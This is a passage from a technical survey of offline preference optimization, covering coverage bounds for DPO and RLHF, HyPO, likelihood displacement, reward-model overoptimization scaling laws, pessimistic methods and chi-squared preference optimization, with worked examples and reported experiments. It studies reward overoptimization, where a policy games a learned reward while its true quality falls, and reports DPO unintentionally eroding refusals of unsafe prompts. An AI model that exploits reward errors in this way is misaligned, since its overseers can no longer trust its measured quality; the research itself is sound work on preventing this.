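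Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, its shortfall on the true objective satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r^*(y) - \hat r(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\big].$$

This follows because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned objective, so the shortfall can come only from $\hat r$ underrating responses from $\pi^*$ or overrating responses from $\hat\pi$. If neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does, a change of measure shows that the shortfall is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

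The optimal policy is fixed, and it may stay close to the data. The learned policy depends on the errors in $\hat r$, so it may go wherever those errors are largest. Nothing in DPO limits how far, and Song and colleagues therefore use the global coefficient:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big).$$

For RLHF, they add the assumption that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy could always stay at the reference policy and pay no KL penalty. Moving away can raise its average score by at most $2R'$, so the best policy never pays a penalty larger than that. Its KL from the reference policy is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, and the data need to cover only the policies in a KL ball of that radius:

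$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big).$$

The local coefficient $C_{2R'/\beta}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, so with equally accurate rewards the bound for RLHF is never worse.

### A counterexample with three responses

An upper bound cannot show that DPO really needs global coverage, because a better proof might give a better bound. Song and colleagues therefore construct a case in which DPO fails. The following numbers fit their construction, with $\beta = 1$:

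| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stray | 0.543 | 0.362 | 0.095 |

The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, so the true reward gap between them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. Labellers therefore prefer $y_1$ 60% of the time. The stray policy implies the same gap, because $0.543/0.362$ is also 1.5. Every comparison in the data is between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the two policies have the same DPO loss, even though the stray policy has moved 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$.

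More labels would not help. Xiong and colleagues had already observed that even with unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss determines preferences only among responses the data source can produce.

The stray policy sometimes generates a response that the reference policy never generates, so its KL from the reference policy is infinite and its value on the true objective is $-\infty$. Yet its implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each only 0.1 too low, which gives a mean squared error of 0.01.

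Comparisons cannot enforce that standard of accuracy, because they provide information only about differences in reward. The policy $(0.06, 0.04, 0.90)$ also gets the difference right. The same problem affects identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Song and colleagues prove that a policy can minimise the IPO loss exactly and still have infinite KL.

Other papers describe this freedom in terms of the two probabilities in a comparison. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that minimising the loss puts only one constraint on the two probabilities, so a line of solutions is equally good, including some with both probabilities close to zero. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), driving the losing response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the winning response's probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability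 taken from the pair goes to responses that nobody compared.

### How realistic the assumptions are

A softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, never produces an exact zero. If the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-9}$ instead of zero, the stray policy's KL drops from infinity to about 1.7 nats, which is still a large penalty when $\beta = 1$.

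The infinite loss in the counterexample comes entirely from the KL penalty, so it would occur even if $y_3$ were an excellent response. Moving 9.5% of the probability can reduce the average true reward by at most $0.19R$. The result is therefore most worrying if we consider distance from the reference policy harmful in itself or a sign of harms that the reward doesn't capture.

The argument also holds when the reference probability is tiny but not zero. In another construction, Song and colleagues give one response such a probability and an implicit reward that is far too high. Suppose its probability is $10^{-8}$, its reward is 100 points too high, and every other reward is exact. The mean squared error on the data is only $10^{-4}$. But with $\beta = 1$ and true rewards of ordinary size, the corresponding policy gives that response almost every time.

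The counterexample also depends on the reward model being bounded. A reward model that overrated the same response by 100 points would lead RLHF to the same bad policy, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if learned rewards could grow without limit. They justify the bound by saying that developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. This describes common practice fairly, but it means the theorem compares RLHF with a limit on rewards to DPO without one.

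The safeguard is weak when $\beta$ is small. If scores lie between $-1$ and $1$, the best policy under the learned reward can make a response up to $e^{2/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. That factor is about 7.4 for $\beta = 1$ and 485 million for $\beta = 0.1$. In the worst case, the reward model gives a rare response the top score and every other response the bottom score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-8}$ would then have a probability of about 83%.

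The KL-ball coefficient can be even larger. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ball has a radius of 20 nats. If the least likely 100-token response has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$, a policy could assign it a probability of 1.8%, otherwise follow the reference policy, and still be inside the ball. The coefficient is then more than $10^{468}$, whereas Song and colleagues assume it is reasonably small.

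For a policy that maximises the learned objective exactly, one can use the limit of $e^{2R'/\beta}$ directly, without the KL ball. But even that limit, 485 million, is too large to give a useful numerical guarantee. To bring $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ below one point, the mean squared error would have to be under about $4\times10^{-18}$. Comparing the two bounds therefore helps show what can go wrong, but not how many comparisons a developer should collect.

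In the same paper, Song and colleagues show that DPO has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it considers only policies whose KL from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. This makes the separation less about online and offline methods than it first appears, because this version of DPO uses the same existing labels and has no separate reward model. It needs only a way to measure and limit the policy's KL during training.

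### HyPO, or DPO with unlabelled samples

Nobody can go through every possible policy and discard those with too much KL. Song and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a penalty. Their algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses. At each step, HyPO calculates the usual DPO loss on a batch of old comparisons. It also samples responses from the current policy and calculates each one's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The update then discourages responses with high log-ratios.

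In the three-response example, where $y_3$ has a reference probability of $10^{-9}$, about one in ten samples from the stray policy would be $y_3$, with a log-ratio of 18.4. HyPO's penalty would push the probability of $y_3$ back down without anyone labelling it. But the penalty applies because the reference policy rarely generates $y_3$, so it would be just as strong if $y_3$ were the best answer.

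The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models, a family of open language models, for one pass over about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the summaries. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
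| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The improvement is clearer for the larger model. For the smaller one, the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 points for each method, so a four-point difference from three runs is weak evidence. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes, HyPO also kept the KL on held-out posts lower than DPO did.

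They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on UltraFeedback, a general dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

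These results show that the penalty helps, but they are only loosely connected to the theorem. A KL of 49 nats implies that some response is at least $e^{49}$, or more than $10^{21}$, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, so the coverage bound gives no useful guarantee at that distance. The published figures also compare DPO and HyPO at different KLs. Comparing HyPO with DPO runs that reach the same KL, through earlier stopping or a larger $\beta$, would better show whether the fresh samples matter or whether staying closer to the reference policy is enough. Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses.

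The HyPO results date from 2024 and come from models that were small even by that year's standards. There seem to be no independent tests of the algorithm. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with a different algorithm, also called HyPO, which changes how DPO uses its reference policy.

The closest later evidence comes from *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They added a KL penalty to SAIL, a form of online DPO, and found that the modified version outperformed the original on language-model alignment. But SAIL collects new preference labels during training instead of relying on a fixed set. They call their penalty a reverse KL, but it averages over the reference policy's responses, so it is a forward KL in the terms used here. It penalises the new policy for giving low probability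 to responses that are likely under the reference policy, while HyPO's penalty applies to responses the new policy generates that are unlikely under the reference policy.

Sampling is the slowest part of HyPO. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) say generation is 10 to 100 times slower than training, and propose a penalty that needs no samples. They split the DPO loss into one part that depends on the labels and another that only keeps the policy near the reference. Because the second part needs no labels, it can include responses that nobody compared. Their method treats all these unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

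This would work well in the three-response example because $y_3$ is the only unlabelled response. But in a real language model, the hyper response contains nearly all the probability. The method can stop both labelled responses from losing probability together, but it doesn't detect probability moving from good unlabelled responses to bad ones, which fresh samples would reveal.

### When shared features replace coverage

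The three-response example treats $y_3$ as unrelated to the other two. If the responses share features, DPO can learn to produce a better response than any in its data.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. The features of the three responses are $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, but its conclusion requires the reverse order. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so $y_3$ is best, although it appears in no comparison.

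The labels show that $y_2$ is 4.5 points better than $y_1$. The step from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features in exactly the same way as the step from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so a linear model has to score $y_3$ another 4.5 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, DPO moves the three probabilities from one third each to about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. Although $y_2$ won the comparisons, it becomes less likely, and the policy is much better because nearly all the probability moves to $y_3$.

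This example qualifies Pan and colleagues' claim that DPO cannot promote a good response missing from its data. DPO can do so here because the missing response shares features with responses in the data. The example also shows that a winning response can lose probability even when nothing has gone wrong.

Song and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning against a learned reward made the winning responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely.

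They then removed the shared features, so that each of the 500 responses had its own parameters. In this "tabular" version, the comparisons covered only half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though those responses had random rewards and many were bad.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and labellers prefer B to A. Each response has its own logit, the score that a softmax turns into a probability. Each DPO update raises B's logit by as much as it lowers A's and leaves C's unchanged. Once B's logit has risen by 1 and A's has fallen by 1, A's probability is 0.565 and B's is 0.418. C's probability has also risen, from 0.010 to 0.017, regardless of C's quality and only because A held most of the probability and lost much of it.

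### Likelihood displacement

Real language models do share features between responses, but the shared features don't always help. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred responses in its own training data less likely. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

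In their simplest experiments, each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of that probability moved to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the answers that became more likely.

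Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. Training on a pair pushes the model along the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's, and each token's score rises or falls according to how well its own vector aligns with that difference. Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at $-1$ and "Never" at $-1.5$. If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is $+0.5$, which points towards agreement. A step of that size raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most.

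As in the linear example of Song and colleagues, training moves the model past the winning response in the direction that separates it from the losing one. Whether this leads to a better response depends on whether that direction in the model's features matches the difference the labeller cared about.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes while reading the winner and the loser. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is $H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$, and it is higher when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with CHES scores that differed between groups. Winning responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response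 into the other did not predict this loss.

Their most worrying experiment used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model labeled refusals as better. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For the smaller Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

The problem was that both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so those labels only ranked one refusal against another and gave no direct information about whether refusing was better than complying. Poor coverage in the sense of large probability ratios is not an obvious explanation, because each model wrote its own training responses and Llama already complied about a quarter of the time.

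Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which are pairs whose answers clearly differ. Training on these pairs instead of the full set prevented the fall, and it raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but above 15% the refusal rate fell again.

These cases were chosen to be difficult. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests displacement is often benign there. Anyone training a model on fixed comparisons should still test its outputs afterwards, because the loss can fall whether displacement is benign or harmful.

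### The shape of the loss

Another line of theory gives fixed comparisons a more favourable result, though it also identifies a weakness of the DPO loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse DPO, IPO and several related methods together. With Bradley-Terry labels and the usual reference policy, their benchmark for DPO is the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. They prove that

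$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{B}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the trained policy's loss is above the minimum, and $C$ limits how much the policy's squared error in log-probabilities can grow from the data to the responses of $\pi^*$. The constant $B$ comes from a bound on the log-probabilities, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the policy moves away from the best fit.

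The coverage term involves only $\pi^*$. This can be reconciled with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because Agarwal and colleagues assume that every policy gives every response at least some minimum probability, which rules out the exact zeros in the counterexample. They also use a different measure of success, a KL divergence averaged over the responses of $\pi^*$, which puts the stray policy $(0.543, 0.362, 0.095)$ only 0.1 nats from the optimum. The bound limits how much probability can stray, but adds no extra penalty for straying to a response the reference policy would almost never write.

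Shared features can also improve the coverage term, but the other constants are less favorable. For 100-token responses, the assumption about minimum probabilities puts $B$ above 4,000, so $e^B$ is far too large for the bound to be a practical guarantee.

The curvature term is more useful because it suggests a testable change to the loss. DPO's logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 when the scaled gap between two responses is zero, but only about 0.0007 when the gap is 7.3, so once the gap is wide, large errors barely change the loss. A squared loss, as in IPO, has the same curvature everywhere.

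Agarwal and colleagues compared the two losses on TL;DR with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. With the logistic loss, summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse. With the squared loss, they improved at a similar rate and stayed good. The logistic loss pushed the average gap in log-probability between paired responses to about 73 nats, compared with fewer than 5 for the squared loss. With DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 73 nats implies the preferred response would win 99.9% of the time, which is far more certainty than a single label can justify.

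The logistic loss on a single labelled pair always falls as the gap widens. The squared loss in this experiment was lowest at a gap of $1/\beta$, or 2 nats, and rose beyond that. Stopping training early has a similar effect, and Agarwal and colleagues treat it as another way to limit which policies training can reach. But a different loss doesn't make up for missing data. The counterexample of Song and colleagues also applies to IPO, because a squared loss on comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ is no more sensitive to the probability of $y_3$ than a logistic one.

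## Pessimistic methods for poorly covered data

When developers can't collect new labels, they can use pessimistic methods, which give low scores to responses that the existing labels cover poorly. The policy then moves towards those responses only on strong evidence. This is meant to prevent overoptimization, in which a policy's true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising.

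### How overoptimization depends on the data

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against those models.

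The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from that starting point. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve, $d(a - b\log d)$. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

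Poor coverage explains the fall in true reward better than simple noise does. The labelled responses came from the policy before optimisation, so the reward model is least reliable on the responses that optimisation makes more common. If the learned reward were instead the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing responses with higher learned rewards would always raise the true reward on average, though by less than expected.

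DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also describes how win rates change with KL for DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

These studies did not establish how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model. They imagine a large pool of responses whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If labellers compare $M$ pairs and the policy moves at most $K$ nats from a reference policy that ignores reward, the average gain is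 at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Someone who knew all their rewards could at best pick the highest-reward one, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, the limit is about $4.2\sigma$, and moving beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise it. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise these figures to only $5.2\sigma$ and 13.3 nats.

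The model ignores shared features, but its square-root-of-a-logarithm law fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

By this measure, the DPO models of Song and colleagues moved much too far. They were trained on about 93,000 comparisons, for which $\log(1+2pM)$ is at most 12.1 nats, and ended 45 and 69 nats from the reference policy. Moving that far isn't necessarily harmful, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that don't affect reward.

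### One response with many labels and one with a single label

Suppose labellers compare two candidate responses, A and B, with the same standard answer, whose reward we set to zero. A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons, so its estimated reward is about 1. B wins its only comparison. Maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the labels most probable, gives B an infinite reward. A policy that maximises estimated reward therefore always answers B.

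B may well be a poor response, since even with a true reward of $-1$ it would win a single comparison 27% of the time. If labellers compare ten such responses once each, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins. A policy that searches more widely for high scores is more likely to find a response that won by chance.

Pessimism replaces each estimate with the lowest reward that is plausible given the labels. At 95% confidence, A beats the standard answer at least 71% of the time, so its reward is at least 0.89. B won its only comparison, but a response with a 5% chance of winning would do that one time in twenty, so we can only conclude that B's chance is at least 5%. B's lower bound is therefore $-2.94$, and the pessimistic policy chooses A. B would need nine wins in nine comparisons for its lower bound to exceed A's.

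The general argument is short. Let $L(y)$ be a lower bound on the true reward $r(y)$ of every response, let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound, and let $y^*$ be any response we would like to match. Then

$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \le r(y^*) - L(\hat y) \le r(y^*) - L(y^*).$$

The shortfall depends only on how uncertain we are about $y^*$. Pessimism therefore needs only single-policy coverage, and the data can cover other responses arbitrarily poorly. Xiong and colleagues apply the same principle to the KL-penalised objective, using a reward estimate that is a lower bound with high probability.

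### Lower bounds for reward models

For language models, the lower bound has to apply to responses that nobody compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how to calculate one when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They score a policy by

$$\hat J(\pi) = v_\pi^\top\hat\theta - f\sqrt{v_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_\pi}, \qquad v_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - \phi_0,$$

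where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differ in each direction, and $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with the number of comparisons $n$. (They add a small constant to $\Sigma$ when it has no inverse.) The square root is the feature-coverage measure again, now serving as a penalty.

The reference vector $\phi_0$ matters because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature. Without a reference vector, the penalty for this uncertainty could be arbitrarily large, although the first feature cannot affect the choice between them. Subtracting $\phi_0 = (1,0)$ from both feature vectors sets the first feature to zero, so it no longer adds to the penalty.

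Zhu and colleagues then construct a problem with four responses where, for any number of comparisons $n$ above one, the policy that chooses the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. Both policies start from the same maximum likelihood estimate of the reward, so fitting the reward this way is not what makes the first policy fail. They also prove that no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

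Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond linear rewards. They keep every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. They then score each policy by its lowest value under any of these functions, measured relative to a reference distribution, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Their coverage coefficient concerns errors in reward differences. Let $e_r(y,y')$ be the true reward gap between two responses minus the gap under a candidate reward function $r$. If the data source $\mu$ generates both compared responses and also serves as the reference distribution, the coefficient is

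$$C_r(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}[e_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

The coefficient $C_r$ is the largest factor by which an error on the data can grow when one response comes from $\pi$ instead. Its square is at most the worst probability ratio. In the earlier three-response example, where the target policy answers C 80% of the time, the worst ratio is 80. There, $C_r^2$ is about 31.6 if any reward function is possible, and less if the responses share features.

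With $N$ comparisons, the learned policy falls short of any target policy $\pi$ by an amount of order $C_r(\pi)/\sqrt N$, times factors for the size of the reward class and the range of rewards. If $\pi$ is the policy that produced the data, $C_r(\pi)$ is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as $\pi$.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that when labels apply to whole sequences of actions, the data must cover whole sequences. In some problems, the data cover every individual step well, but a substantial shortfall remains no matter how many comparisons one collects.

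Neither method is practical for a large network. Zhan and colleagues say their worst-case search is computationally hard in general, but they suggest an approximation. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical form of pessimism, and they think their theory justifies it.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The evidence that a KL penalty works this way is weak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Huang and colleagues, whose paper uses the average ratio as its coverage coefficient, explain why KL is the wrong quantity to penalise.

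Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, and a policy has coverage coefficient $C$. The reward model can then overrate the policy by about $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. A penalty of $\beta C$ limits the net overrating, because

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C - \beta C \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every possible $C$. However far the policy moves, the penalty grows faster than the possible error. Apart from constants, this is a chi-squared penalty.

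A KL penalty gives no such limit because a policy can have a very large $C$ and a small KL. In the earlier example, where response C's probability rises from $10^{-10}$ to 0.01, this bound allows an error of 10 points when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ subtracts only 0.017.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with four responses. With 1,000 comparisons, their example has these values:

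| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

The learner's only candidates are the two reward columns, one of which is correct. There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case both columns fit the labels equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one and uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$, the resulting policy gives the rare, bad response 96% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the same mistaken rewards and $\beta$, the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose produces a policy that gives the bad response about 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99.4% of the time.

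A larger $\beta$ would also help here. At $\beta = 0.15$, the KL policy gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which a large $\beta$ keeps the policy from favouring the best response enough because that response is only slightly better than the rest. Across the two prompts, every choice of $\beta$ leaves the KL policy with a shortfall of at least order $1/\log n$ with constant probability, while the shortfall with their penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many comparisons, while halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons.

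### Chi-squared preference optimization

The method that follows from this argument, chi-squared preference optimization or $\chi$PO, changes one term of DPO. Let $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO gives each response the score $\beta\log z$, while $\chi$PO gives it

$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

The loss is otherwise the same, except that $\chi$PO clips very large score differences.

The new score comes from the same algebra as DPO. For many penalties of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, the optimal policy satisfies $r = \beta f'(z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in a comparison. The chi-squared divergence has $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$. Used alone, it can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula then fails. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL, for which $f(z) = z\log z$, to keep every probability positive. The derivative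 of the sum is $z + \log z$, and the $z$ term, which comes from the chi-squared divergence, makes the method pessimistic.

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's score by one point from $z = 1$ requires DPO to make the response 22,000 times as likely, while $\chi$PO needs to make it only about 8.8 times as likely. A $\chi$PO policy can therefore represent the same preference while staying much closer to the data.

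For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, a suitable choice of $\beta$ limits the shortfall in true reward to the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C^{\pi^*}$ is the average ratio of $\pi^*$, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $V$ limits the differences in score, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears. But the best $\beta$ depends on that coverage, which nobody knows in advance. A value chosen without this knowledge gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also large for wide reward ranges, at about 22,000 for $R = 5$, because near-certain preferences reveal little about the size of a reward gap.

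Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO on the TL;DR summarisation data with a Pythia model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates and standard errors over three runs:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
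| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

Unlike $\chi$PO, DPO collapses when $\beta$ is small. However, the same $\beta$ constrains $\chi$PO much more strongly, so each row compares the two methods at different levels of caution. In the first row, which uses DPO's standard setting, the two are practically equal. The experiment shows that $\chi$PO is much less sensitive to a poor setting, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

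### The dispute over adding a supervised loss

A simpler proposal keeps the DPO loss and adds a supervised one, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to known responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)].$$

Liu, Cen, Fisch and their colleagues proposed versions of this in three papers in 2024. In practice, the extra term often uses the winning responses from the dataset.

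As Huang and colleagues reconstruct it, Liu and colleagues' argument that their method is pessimistic starts from the same worst-case search as in Zhan and colleagues. This search chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. Liu and colleagues prove that it needs only single-policy coverage, even for general reward classes. To get a usable loss, they reverse the order, first finding the least favourable reward and then the best policy for it. For a reward $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$, the most any policy can gain over the reference policy, after subtracting the KL penalty, is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The least favourable reward makes this gain small while still fitting the labels. Minimising this forward KL is the same as minimising a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses.

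The order of the two steps doesn't matter if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards, which Cen and colleagues studied, satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

The four-response example shows why convexity matters. If neither rare response appears in the data, a policy that must do well under both reward columns chooses the safe response, which earns 0.5 under each. If the steps are reversed, the learner must first pick one column, and it then chooses a rare response. The supervised loss has the same value for both, so it cannot break the tie. If the class also contained the average of the two columns, each rare response would score 0.5, the same as the safe one, and the learner would choose the safe response nearly every time. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised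 loss has the same $1/\log n$ problem as DPO with a KL penalty alone.

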